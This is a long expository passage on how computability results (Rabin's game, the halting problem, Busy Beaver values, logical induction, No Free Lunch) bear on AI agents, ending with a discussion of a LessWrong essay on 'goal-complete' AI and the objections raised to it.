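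This procedure lists *G*, so the first condition holds. The second holds because each program adds at most one number, and only programs 0 to *n* − 1 can add a number no greater than 2*n*. At most *n* of the 2*n* + 1 numbers from 0 to 2*n* are therefore in *G*. This is true for every *n*, so infinitely many numbers are outside *G*. The third holds because if program *e* lists an infinite set, it eventually lists a number greater than 2*e*. The first such number it lists is in *G*, so the set is not entirely outside *G*.

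Suppose a program could compute a winning reply *f*(*i*) to every *i*. As Suppes (1958) explains in his *Review of Rabin, Effective computability of winning strategies*, a program could then list the numbers *i* + *f*(*i*) for *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. These numbers would all be outside *G*, because each reply wins, and there would be infinitely many of them, because *i* + *f*(*i*) is never less than *i*. But no program can list an infinite set of numbers outside *G*, so no program can compute a winning reply to every *i*.

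Levin's search cannot help Player II, because a reply *j* is safe if no *k* makes *g*(*k*) equal to *i* + *j*, and checking finitely many values of *k* does not establish this. A halting tester would be enough, since Player II could use it to find a *j* for which the search for *k* never stops. Some games would need more than a halting tester. *Complexity of winning strategies* (Blass, 1972) studies games in which the players take turns choosing numbers for ever. It shows that no fixed level of the hierarchy of uncomputable problems it uses covers the winning strategies of all such games with computable rules.

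Suppes reports that if the game is repeated and Player II always uses the same computable strategy, Player I can find a way to win after finitely many plays. Player I can try *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, note each reply, and keep listing *G*. Since the strategy cannot avoid *G* every time, one of the sums of *i* and the reply eventually appears in the list. The search works because Player I can recognise when this happens, and can win from then on by repeating that *i* with the right *k*. If Player II always picks 1, for instance, Player I only has to pick an *i* one less than some member of *G*.

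Rabin's theorem concerns only guaranteed wins, so a program may still give Player II a high chance of winning. Suppose we change Post's recipe so that program *e* has to list a number greater than 100*e*. The resulting set *G* is still simple, but it contains at most about 1% of the numbers up to any large limit. Player II can then pick *j* at random from a long enough range and win about 99% of the time, whatever Player I does. This fails for other choices of *G*, including sets Post constructed and called hypersimple. For those sets, no program can guarantee Player II even a 1% chance of winning against every *i*, even with a source of random numbers.

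### Opponents with no computable best reply

Rabin's game has infinitely many possible moves, but a game with only two can cause similar trouble if the players repeat it forever. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

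A strategy is a best reply to an opponent's strategy if no other strategy scores higher against it. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Zame and Nachbar (1996) proved that some computable strategies have no computable best reply. Their result holds for a large class of repeated games with discounted payoffs, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, use a similar method for games in which the score is the long-run average payoff. Here is a simplified version of their construction. The opponent treats rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as tests. The right move in round 2^*n* depends on what program number *n* does when it runs on its own number:

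- If the program stops and outputs 0, the agent should cooperate.
- If it stops and outputs anything else, the agent should defect.
- If it never stops, either move is acceptable.

Because the opponent cannot mark a test at once, it simulates a few more steps of these programs in each round and checks the agent's old moves against any new results. It always cooperates unless it finds a mistake, after which it defects for ever. A program can carry out this strategy, since each round requires only a finite amount of simulation.

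An agent that passes every test can defect in all the other rounds and get 4 each time. The tests become so rare that they do not affect its long-run average, which is 4, the highest possible. But once the opponent finds a mistake, the agent gets at most 1 in every later round, so its long-run average is at most 1.

Every computable, deterministic agent eventually makes a mistake that the opponent detects. Suppose that one never did. Both players are programs, so we could simulate their game up to any round. We could then write a program that takes a number *n* and outputs 1 if the agent cooperates in round 2^*n* and 0 if it defects. This program itself has a number, *m*. If it outputs 0 when run on *m*, the agent defects in round 2^*m*, but the right move is to cooperate. If it outputs 1, the agent cooperates, but the right move is to defect. Either way, the agent fails test *m*, and the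 opponent eventually detects the mistake.

The best possible average is 4 and no such agent gets more than 1, so settling for a nearly best reply does not help. Fortnow and Whang prove a stronger result, in which the opponent needs only polynomial time and the agent is compared only with strategies that make the same opening moves, so that one early mistake does not decide the outcome. Even then, for any fixed margin below 1 point per round, no computable reply always comes within that margin of the best.

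If the discount factor is fixed and the agent has the opponent's program, however, a nearly best reply is computable. As in discounted planning, rounds beyond some horizon add almost nothing to the score. The agent can run the opponent's program against every sequence of moves up to the horizon and choose the sequence that scores highest. If the opponent discovers a mistake after that, the punishment barely lowers the score. So Zame and Nachbar's theorem rules out computing a perfect reply to certain opponents, but the agent can still compute replies as close to perfect as one likes. The required horizon grows as the discount factor gets closer to 1, and Fortnow and Whang show that their negative results return if the agent has to do well as the factor approaches 1.

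The argument requires an opponent that can punish the agent. In matching pennies, an agent that wants the coins to match can get the full payoff whichever side the opponent shows. If it has the opponent's program, it can run the program and copy the next move. Dargaj and Simonsen prove that, with long-run average payoffs, there is a computable opponent against which the agent has a best reply but no computable best reply exactly when some move by the opponent lowers the agent's maximum payoff for the round. Anyone can check whether such a move exists from the table of payoffs.

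Sometimes even an agent with unlimited computing power has no best reply. In another of Dargaj and Simonsen's constructions, applied here to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent defects until the agent first defects, in round *t*, and afterwards defects only in every (*t* + 1)th round. If the agent keeps defecting from then on, it gets an average of (4*t* + 1)/(*t* + 1), which is 3.7 if it first defects in round 9 and 3.97 if it waits until round 99. The average is always higher if the agent waits longer, but an agent that never defects gets an average of 0. Very simple programs can get as close to 4 as one likes, so the lack of a best reply here has nothing to do with computability.

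### Reaching something and keeping something true

In Rabin's game, Player II needs a number that will never appear in a list. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent needs a series of moves in which the opponent will never find a mistake. Both goals require something to stay true forever, which no finite amount of evidence can confirm.

Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such goals, with operators that mean "always" and "eventually". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses it to describe some standard control problems. The table adds a goal with a deadline for comparison.

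| Goal | Can success show itself in finite time? | Can failure show itself in finite time? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a pole upright for 100 steps | Yes | Yes |
| Eventually get a car to the top of a hill | Yes | No |
| Keep a pole upright for ever | No | Yes |
| Eventually get a pendulum upright and keep it there for ever | No | No |

An agent can achieve a permanent goal without ever being able to confirm it. If a lamp stays on unless somebody presses a switch, the agent can keep it on by never pressing the switch. Finding a strategy by trial and error is difficult, however, because a strategy that has worked for a million steps may fail at the next one. When the goal is to reach something, the agent can stop searching once it succeeds, and a failed attempt wastes only time if the agent can start again.

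One way around this is to search for a proof that a strategy will never fail. A proof is a finite text that a program can check, so a search can recognise one. Marcus Hutter's algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* searches through proofs for a related reason. It is meant for problems whose answers may be hard to test, so it uses proofs to establish that a program solves the problem.

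A proof search succeeds only if a proof exists. Suppose Player II in Rabin's game looks for safe replies using a formal system that proves only true statements. A program can list all the numbers that the system proves to be outside *G*, and because *G* is simple, that list is finite. If Player I picks a number larger than every number on the list, Player II still has infinitely many safe replies, but the system cannot prove any of them safe.

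### Learning from a limited number of trials

Yang and colleagues studied agents that do not know their environment's transition probabilities. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The agent makes *N* practice moves, returning to the start whenever it likes, and then commits to a strategy. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the strategy's chance of achieving the goal must be within *ε* of the best possible. *N* may depend on *ε*, *δ*, the goal and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities.

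They prove that a goal in linear temporal logic is learnable in this sense exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has achieved it. Of the four goals in the table, only the one with a deadline qualifies.

Their main example has two possible environments. The agent starts in a hallway with two buttons. In the first environment, each press of the left button takes the agent to a good room with probability *p*, and each press of the right button takes it to a bad room with probability *p*. Otherwise it stays in the hallway. The second environment swaps the buttons' effects. The agent can leave either room only by restarting during practice.

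An agent that always presses the correct button reaches the good room with probability 1. But if it has never left the hallway during practice, it can only guess which button that is. The probability of this is at least (1 − *p*)^*N*, and a guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the environments. To keep the risk of failure down to *δ*, the agent therefore needs

*N* ≥ log(2*δ*)/log(1 − *p*).

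With *δ* = 0.1, this is 16 practice moves if *p* is 0.1, about 1,600 if *p* is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if *p* is one in a million. Whatever *N* the agent chooses, it is too small for some value of *p*. Yang and colleagues tested existing learning algorithms on this example with values of *p* from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as *p* fell.

The goal of never entering the bad room is just as hard to learn, because the same button is correct for both goals. But the two kinds of goal differ in difficulty when planning for a known POMDP.

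The proof of this result does not use the halting problem. It counts only practice moves and allows the agent unlimited computing time. An agent that was told the transition probabilities could easily calculate the correct button. Knowing the smallest transition probability would also be enough, because the agent could then work out how long to practise. An agent that kept practising until it left the hallway would leave with probability 1 and would then know which button to press, but it cannot name a sufficient number of moves in advance.

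In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) consider goals that assign a score to every infinite history of states and actions. They show that if a program can read a history and calculate its score to any desired precision, the goal can be learned within a bounded amount of computing time and a bounded number of practice moves.

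The proof works because such a program can read only finitely many steps before it gives an estimate. So for any *ε*, a program can calculate a horizon *H* such that histories with the same first *H* steps have scores within *ε* of each other. The agent can then ignore everything after step *H* and use a known method for learning tasks of fixed length. Discounted rewards meet the condition, but "eventually reach the good room" does not, because two histories can agree for any finite number of steps and still score 0 and 1.

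Yang and colleagues apply the theorem to three goals from earlier research whose learnability was unknown. In one, the reward depends on a finite record of what has happened so far. Another uses discounting to approximate a goal in temporal logic. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary for learnability, though they conjecture that it covers most of the learnable goals researchers have proposed.

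Suppose the score in the hallway is discounted, so that the agent gets 0.9^*T* if it reaches the good room at step *T* and 0 if it never does. If *p* is 0.001, always pressing the correct button gives an expected score of about 0.009. An agent that always presses the wrong button scores 0, which is within 0.01 of the best possible. By this measure it has learned a nearly optimal strategy, although it will never reach the good room.

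## Checking which cases count and how long the agent may take

The halting theorem is about a tester that has to be right about every program, however long the program runs. An argument about agents may not involve either condition, because an agent might only ever deal with ordinary programs or only care what happens before a deadline.

### Almost all programs of one kind

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) describes an algorithm that decides halting for almost all programs of a common kind of Turing machine, meaning that the share of *n*-state programs it can decide approaches 100% as *n* grows. The machine's tape has a left end but no right end, and the head starts on the leftmost cell. If the head tries to move left from that cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends, which does not count as halting.

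The algorithm runs the program until it halts, falls off the tape or enters some state for the second time. The first two cases settle the answer, and in the third the algorithm stops without one. It never needs more than *n* steps, because a program still running by then must have repeated a state.

It rarely gives up, because the head of a randomly programmed machine usually falls off the end before any state repeats. We can fill in the program's table by choosing each instruction at random when the machine first needs it. Each time the machine enters a new state, its next move is then equally likely to be left or right, so the head moves like a random walk until a state repeats. Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walk on a line returns to its starting point with probability 1, so a head moving this way eventually falls off the end. If the program has enough states, this will probably happen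 before any state repeats.

In half of all programs, the head falls off the tape at the very first step, but the rest can take a long time. By a rough calculation from the same probabilities, the algorithm decides about 85% of programs with a thousand states, and reaches 99% only for programs with about 46 million states.

These programs are easy because they do almost nothing. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that almost every program of this kind gives an output for only finitely many inputs. They also warn that such results depend on what counts as a program. If texts with syntax errors counted as C++ programs, almost every C++ program would be trivial.

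Many textbooks use a tape that is endless in both directions. The head cannot fall off such a tape, so the proof fails. Hamkins and Miasnikov left open whether the theorem holds for these machines, and proved only that an algorithm can decide at least 13.5% of cases. That figure comes from programs that never halt because none of their instructions leads to the halt state. Each of a program's 2*n* instructions can lead to any of the *n* states or to the halt state, so the share of such programs is (*n*/(*n* + 1))^(2*n*), which approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, as *n* grows.

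*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) introduces the term "almost decidable" for questions that an algorithm can settle on a recognisable set of cases whose share approaches 100%. In some programming languages, halting is not almost decidable. Suppose that a language lets a program end with a comment, which the computer ignores, and that a tester is never wrong but may answer "don't know". The program `contrary` from the halting proof can be written so that it loops if the tester answers "stops" and stops otherwise, and any comment can be added at its end.

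With a comment added at the end, `contrary` still does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so the tester has to answer "don't know" when asked whether this longer program stops on its own text. If `contrary` and the mark that opens the comment take up *L* bits, then at any length above *L*, one in every 2^*L* texts starts with them. The tester's failure rate therefore never falls below 1 in 2^*L*, however long the programs get.

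By contrast, the share of *n*-state Turing machine tables that contain a particular block of instructions shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, because each instruction has 4(*n* + 1) possible forms.

The guaranteed failure rate can be extremely small, about 10^(−301) if *L* is 1,000. The argument shows that no tester's failures disappear entirely, but it doesn't show that failures are common.

### Every program with five states

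Another way to restrict the cases is to consider only very small programs. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined *S*(*n*) as the largest number of steps an *n*-state machine with two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape that is endless in both directions. Finding these numbers is called the Busy Beaver problem.

Anyone who knew *S*(*n*) could tell whether a given *n*-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for *S*(*n*) steps. If it had not halted by then, it never would. So no algorithm can compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*, but people can find individual values. By 1983 they had proved that *S*(1) to *S*(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

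In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had proved the value of *S*(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove that this was the maximum. An online group, most of whose members had no academic post, proved it in 2024. They wrote the proof for Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives a readable account of it.

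There are 16,679,880,978,201 possible tables for five-state machines. The group reduced these to 181,385,789 by starting with an empty table and trying the possible instructions only when a machine reached a blank entry. They also skipped machines that differed only in their state names.

The group only had to run a machine to show that it halts. Many of the machines that never halt fall into a loop, which a program can detect. For nearly all the rest, the group used programs that look for a set of configurations that includes the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. A machine that starts inside such a set can never halt. For example, if a machine halts only when it reads a 0 in state E, the head must be on a 1 in every configuration in the set where the machine is in state E. The proof works even if the machine never visits most of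 the configurations in the set.

None of these programs works on every machine, and 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof for all but two machines into Lean, another proof-checking language. The last two translations were complete by 25 July.

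To find out whether a five-state machine that starts on a blank tape ever halts, we can now run it for 47,176,870 steps. If it is still running after that, it will never halt.

### Why six states are harder

The same method reduces the number of six-state machines to about 33 billion. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, 1,303 of them, or about one in 25 million, remained unsettled as of 30 October 2026. That number falls to 608 if equivalent machines are counted once, but some of these machines are extremely difficult to settle.

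One of them, called Antihydra, calculates a sequence that starts at 8. An even number *x* is followed by 3*x*/2, and an odd number *x* by (3*x* − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

We can keep a score that rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd number. Antihydra halts if the score drops below 0. Suppose that even and odd numbers came up like heads and tails, and let *r* be the probability that the score ever falls to one less than its current value. Either it falls at once, or it rises by 2 and then has to fall by 3, so

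*r* = 1/2 + *r*³/2.

The relevant solution is *r* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. In simulations the score has already passed a billion, and the probability that it ever falls all the way back is *r* raised to the power of the score. Blanchard and colleagues put the probability that Antihydra halts at about 10^(−224,394,395).

This is not a proof, because the sequence is not random. It resembles the sequences in the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict certain halting for a machine that someone has proved never halts.

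Someone can have a complete description of what a machine does and still not know whether it halts. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) presents a system that uses Google's Gemini model to find arithmetic rules that summarise many steps of a six-state machine, and then proves the rules in Lean. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), the system found rules for 11 machines that had no documented analysis. Nobody yet knows whether those 11 machines halt.

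The other difficulty is that some unsettled machine may halt only after an extremely long run. The current record for six states is more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. Written as a tower of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), 2↑↑↑5 contains so many 2s that their count is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Nobody can run a machine for that long one step at a time. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of *S*(6), though they admit that earlier predictions of this kind were wrong.

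With more states, the obstacles become more fundamental. A 25-state machine can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so a proof of the value of *S*(25) would also settle the conjecture. A 748-state machine can search for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, this machine never halts, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZF cannot prove that it never halts, so ZF cannot prove the value of *S*(748) either.

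### Programs that people write

Programmers usually have a reason to expect that a loop will end. A termination prover is a tool that looks for such a reason. One common kind is a whole number that gets smaller each time the loop repeats and cannot fall below zero. In this loop, *x* itself is such a number:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - 1
```

If we change the test to "*x* is not 0", the loop still ends for positive numbers but runs forever for negative ones. A prover can show that it runs forever by finding a set of states the program never leaves. If the prover finds no proof that the program ends or that it runs forever, it can answer "unknown", which the halting theorem allows.

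The International Competition on Software Verification compares such tools. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave five language models the 2,328 C programs from the competition's 2025 termination category. The models had to say whether each program terminates on every input, and about two thirds of the programs do. If a model answered "no", it also had to provide a witness, which is a graph that describes an endless run and that a verification tool can check. The competition's scoring penalises mistakes heavily:

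| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | +2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", with a valid witness | +1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

With these scores, answering "terminates" is worth the risk only if it is more than 94% likely to be right. To avoid penalties, Sultan and colleagues sampled ten answers from each model for every program and counted the result as "unknown" if the answers differed. The last column shows how often a correct "does not terminate" came with a valid witness.

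| Model | Score | Valid witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 27.3% |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the competition, behind the specialised tool PROTON. The comparison is imperfect, because the models were not official entrants and the tools ran under strict limits on time and memory. Developers have since released stronger models.

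The models were much better at giving the right answer than at proving it. Most of the rejected witnesses had the correct format but described a run that the checking tool did not accept. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when Sultan and colleagues asked only for a condition on the inputs, such as "*x* is negative", that makes the program run for ever. Its first answer was exactly right 87% of the time on 40 short programs and 77% of the time on 40 others that involved products or squares.

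All the models scored lower on longer programs, and GPT-5's mistakes were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once. Sultan and colleagues note that the competition's programs are more like those found in practice than those designed to defeat a solver. The halting theorem guarantees that each of these models and tools fails on some program, but that program need not resemble any in the test.

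### Deadlines and finite memory

An algorithm can decide whether a program halts within *T* steps by running it for *T* steps. If the program has fixed memory and no outside input, running it for as many steps as it has possible states also shows whether it ever halts.

In practice this often helps very little. A program whose entire state fits into 64 bits has 2^64 possible states, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion steps per second, running through them all would take 585 years. With 1,024 bytes of memory, there are about 10^2,466 states.

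Many programs have shortcuts. If a program counts down from 2^64 to zero, we can see at once that it will stop. But a diagonal argument shows that no shortcut works for every program. Suppose that `halts_within(p, x, T)` always correctly determines whether `p` stops on `x` within `T` steps, and that it always takes far fewer than `T` steps itself. For some large `T`, we could write this program:

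```
contrary_T(p):
    if halts_within(p, p, T):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

When `contrary_T` runs on its own text, it loops if the tester returns true and stops almost immediately afterward if the tester returns false. A tester that answers in far fewer than *T* steps is therefore wrong either way. A correct tester must take about *T* steps in this case, which is no faster than running the program. A 20-digit *T* is quick to write down, but it could mean up to 10^20 steps.

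An algorithm then exists, and the remaining question is how much computation it needs. The same is true of goals. Suppose an agent has two possible actions at each move and has to reach its goal within 64 moves, in an environment that involves no chance and that an algorithm can simulate. The algorithm can decide whether the goal is reachable by trying every sequence of moves, but there are again 2^64 of them.

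Whether there is a faster way depends on the environment. In a maze with a thousand squares, an algorithm can mark the squares reachable after each move, so it never considers more than a thousand positions at a time. In planning problems that describe each situation by a list of features, as in Bylander's PSPACE-completeness result, no known method is fast in every case.

Someone who claims that a task would take any agent too long, rather than that it is impossible, can't rely on the halting theorem. They need to show how much time the task requires and how much the agent has. A result about the hardest cases doesn't establish how long ordinary cases take.

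### Probabilities instead of answers

An agent that can't tell whether a program halts may still be able to estimate how likely it is to halt. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much, because whether a program halts is a matter of logic, and a perfect reasoner would give every provable claim a probability of 1 from the start. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language, including claims about long computations, and revises those probabilities over time.

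The algorithm works like a stock market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that each claim corresponds to a share worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents on day *n* means that the algorithm gives the claim a 50% probability that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps proving more claims. The only condition on the prices is, roughly, that no trading strategy can make unlimited profits if it risks only a limited amount and a program can calculate its trades in polynomial time.

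This condition limits how the algorithm can price halting claims. Suppose a simple rule generates an endless list of programs, all of which halt, though some take an enormous time. Running a program until it halts proves that it does, so every share in "this program halts" eventually turns out to be worth $1. If the algorithm kept pricing such shares below 90 cents, a trader could keep buying them and make unlimited profits. The prices of shares in new programs on the list must therefore approach $1, even while those programs are still running.

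If no trader could exploit a pattern, the prices should match the frequencies. Suppose each program on a list calculates one decimal digit of π, further along than the digit before it, and halts only if that digit is 7. If the digits appear random to every fast trading strategy, the price of "this program halts" should be close to 10 cents until there is time to calculate the digit.

We can also try to defeat the market with a diagonal argument. Program *n* calculates the market's price on day *n* for the claim that program *n* halts. It then halts if the price is below 50 cents and loops forever otherwise. Traders could make unlimited profits by buying if these prices kept falling well below 50 cents, or by selling if they kept rising well above it. The prices must therefore approach 50 cents, much as a reflective oracle has to answer such a question at random.

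Some programs run for ever but cannot be proved to do so, and the theorem prover therefore never settles the claim that such a program halts. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the market can still give this claim a probability above zero, and that the probabilities of the claim and its negation still add up to 1. If Antihydra is such a program, the price of "Antihydra halts" need not fall to zero.

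Logical induction is consistent with the halting theorem. If we treated every price above 50 cents on some fixed day as "halts" and every other price as "runs for ever", we would have a tester that always answers, so it would be wrong about some programs. The guarantees apply only in the long run. The market could misprice its first million claims, because the profit from exploiting those mistakes would be limited. An agent that has to make one decision by Friday cannot rely on the price being accurate by then.

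### Averages over all goals

People sometimes argue that general intelligence is impossible because every agent performs equally well when its results are averaged over all goals. This argument relies on the No Free Lunch theorem rather than the halting theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published a No Free Lunch theorem for optimisation in 1997.

A searcher has a finite set of options, each with one of a finite set of possible scores. It tries the options one at a time, without repeats, and sees the score of each one it tries. The theorem is that, averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to options, all searchers do equally well after any given number of tries.

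Two options, A and B, can each score 0 or 1, which gives only four cases, so we can check them all. One searcher tries A first and the other tries B first.

| Score of A | Score of B | A-first searcher, after one try | B-first searcher, after one try | Best score of either searcher, after two tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
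| **Average** | | **1/2** | **1/2** | **3/4** |

Each searcher wins in one case and loses in another, so their averages are equal. The same is true with more options because, if all assignments count equally, the scores a searcher has already seen give no information about the others. A clever choice of what to try next therefore has no advantage over a random one.

Everything in the table is finite, and an algorithm can calculate all of it, so the theorem has nothing to do with computability. It applies equally to a searcher with unlimited computing power, and even to an uncomputable one, because it concerns only the number of tries.

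The theorem depends on giving every assignment the same weight. Suppose the third row of the table has a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. After one try, the A-first searcher has an average score of 0.8 and the B-first searcher 0.2.

Lattimore and Hutter's *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes this objection to a version of the theorem that covers learning from examples. Equal weights imply that the examples a learner has seen are no evidence about the ones it hasn't. For example, if all sequences of a thousand binary digits are equally likely, then after 999 zeros the last digit is still as likely to be 1 as 0. Anyone who thinks that 999 zeros make another zero more likely therefore rejects equal weights.

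Weighting all cases equally also puts almost all the weight on cases that look like noise. There are fewer than 2^(*n*−10) programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of the 2^*n* strings of *n* binary digits has a description more than 10 bits shorter than itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems people care about, by contrast, share a great deal of structure, and that the built-in biases of neural networks suit that structure well.

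The same reply applies to goals. Suppose thirty true-or-false features describe every situation an agent can be in, which gives about a billion situations, and a goal is any set of situations the agent should bring about. There are then 2 to the power of about a billion possible goals. Fewer than 2^24,001 of them can be described in 24,000 bits, or roughly a page of text. The rest are mostly arbitrary lists of situations that nobody would ask for. If every goal counts equally, an agent could do extremely well on all the goals that fit on a page without noticeably raising its average.

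The reply does not show that any particular agent will do well on the goals people set. To do well, an agent needs assumptions that fit its world, whether it prefers simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's predictor does, or has some other bias. Whether they fit depends on what the world is like, which the No Free Lunch theorem does not establish.

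## Worked case: is a general goal-achiever like a universal computer?

If one agent can do well on most of the goals people set, AI developers might come to use a single design for all of them. Liron Shapira predicted this in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, an essay posted on 20 December 2023 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can match people at most kinds of task. Shapira compared an AI that can pursue any goal with a universal machine, which can run any program. He used computability theory to argue that general agents are coming, and the halting problem came up only when a reader objected.

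### From universal chips to general agents

Shapira's main example is the arcade game. In the 1970s, games had their own circuits, and a Breakout board could only play Breakout. Today a microwave oven contains a chip that can run any program but is programmed to act as a countdown timer. Electric toothbrushes work the same way, as did the guidance computer on the Apollo moon lander. Universal chips replaced specialized circuits even in products that did not need them, such as games as simple as Breakout. Shapira thinks anyone who understood Turing-completeness could have predicted this half a century ago.

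He calls an AI goal-complete if it takes any goal as input and "effectively" steers the future towards it. He expects AI to converge on a general goal-pursuer plus a goal, just as electronics converged on a universal chip plus a program. His reason is that people's tools for bringing about the outcomes they want are still clumsy, as their tools for processing information once were. In 2023 he regarded GPT-4 as the furthest step so far, because it could respond usefully to so many kinds of requests. He did not think AI had converged yet, so he gave little weight to reassurances based on what the language models of the time could not do.

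Shapira's examples do not all fit his definition. In the essay, he says animal brains have a goal-complete architecture, but in the comments he says that animals other than humans are not goal-complete. He also lists natural selection as goal-complete, although nobody can give natural selection a goal.

### The No Free Lunch objection

In *All of Razied's Comments + Replies*, the user Razied raised the first objection, that the No Free Lunch theorem prevents goal-completeness from being a rigorous concept. Razied argued that a program that acts at random does as well as a superintelligence when averaged over all possible goals. Seth Herd replied that the theorem is irrelevant in a world like ours, which has only some of the mathematically possible structures. Razied answered that physics restricts which situations can occur but not which of them somebody might want.

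Neither of them mentioned that a goal-complete AI knows its goal, whereas the theorem is about a searcher that learns how good an option is only by trying it. Suppose one button leads to outcome A, another leads to outcome B, and the agent knows which is which. If a goal is any set of outcomes, there are four goals: A, B, either one, and the empty set, which nothing satisfies. An agent that reads its goal and presses the right button succeeds at three of the four, while one that presses at random succeeds at two on average. The informed agent does better even though every goal counts equally.

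The theorem does apply if the agent knows its goal but not what the buttons do, and if every possible wiring is equally likely. Knowing the goal then doesn't help the agent choose a button. Herd's point about structure matters here because agents in our world can learn what their actions do. In February 2024 Herd linked to *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an explainer by Steven Byrnes. Byrnes thinks planning and inventing technology have very little in common with guessing dice rolls, the kind of task the theorem describes. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* likewise argues that one universal bias can let an algorithm succeed in every interesting field.

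Razied then suggested that a rigorous definition would have to include goals that specify the position of every atom in the universe. People and random agents would both fail at nearly all of these, but because people cannot control individual atoms, not because of the No Free Lunch theorem. Razied accepted Shapira's point about goals that people can easily state in ordinary language.

Shapira objected that Razied was being stricter about goals than people are about computation. Most Turing machines, he wrote, fill their tapes with something like 10^100 nearly random digits, and no computer on Earth could do that either. This is true of real computers, but a universal machine is defined as having unlimited memory and time. Giving an agent the same resources would not make it goal-complete, because no amount of computing would let it work out which of two identical-looking buttons to try first.

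### An agent that acts at random

Razied's next example was an AI that takes random actions until it reaches its goal. It accepts any goal and, Razied said, will eventually reach it, though this might take a very long time. Razied asked whether this AI is goal-complete. If it is not, the important part of the definition is the word "effectively", not the ability to accept any goal.

Suppose the goal is to open an electronic lock with a 20-bit code. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible codes. An agent that tries a random code every second needs about 12 days on average and has a 5% chance of still trying after 36 days. With a 60-bit code, it needs about 36.5 billion years on average, which is more than twice the age of the universe.

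An agent that tries the codes in order never repeats one, so it needs only about half as long. If the code follows no pattern and the lock gives no clues, no agent that can only enter codes will do better. But suppose the lock lights a lamp beside each correct bit after every attempt. An agent that uses the lamps can enter any code, change the bits whose lamps stayed dark, and open the 60-bit lock by its second attempt. The random agent ignores the lamps, so it still needs 36.5 billion years.

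Razied's claim that the random agent always succeeds in the end is also too strong. If the 20-bit lock jams permanently after ten wrong codes, the agent's chance of opening it is about 1 in 105,000. An agent with unlimited room to wander can also fail without making an irreversible mistake. On an endless three-dimensional grid, a random walk has only about a 34% chance of ever returning to its starting point. And if the goal is to keep the lock closed forever, the random agent will eventually fail by opening it.

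The claim holds if the environment has finitely many states and the agent can never enter a state from which it can't reach the goal. Levin's universal search similarly requires that failed attempts do no harm.

### A machine that lists every output

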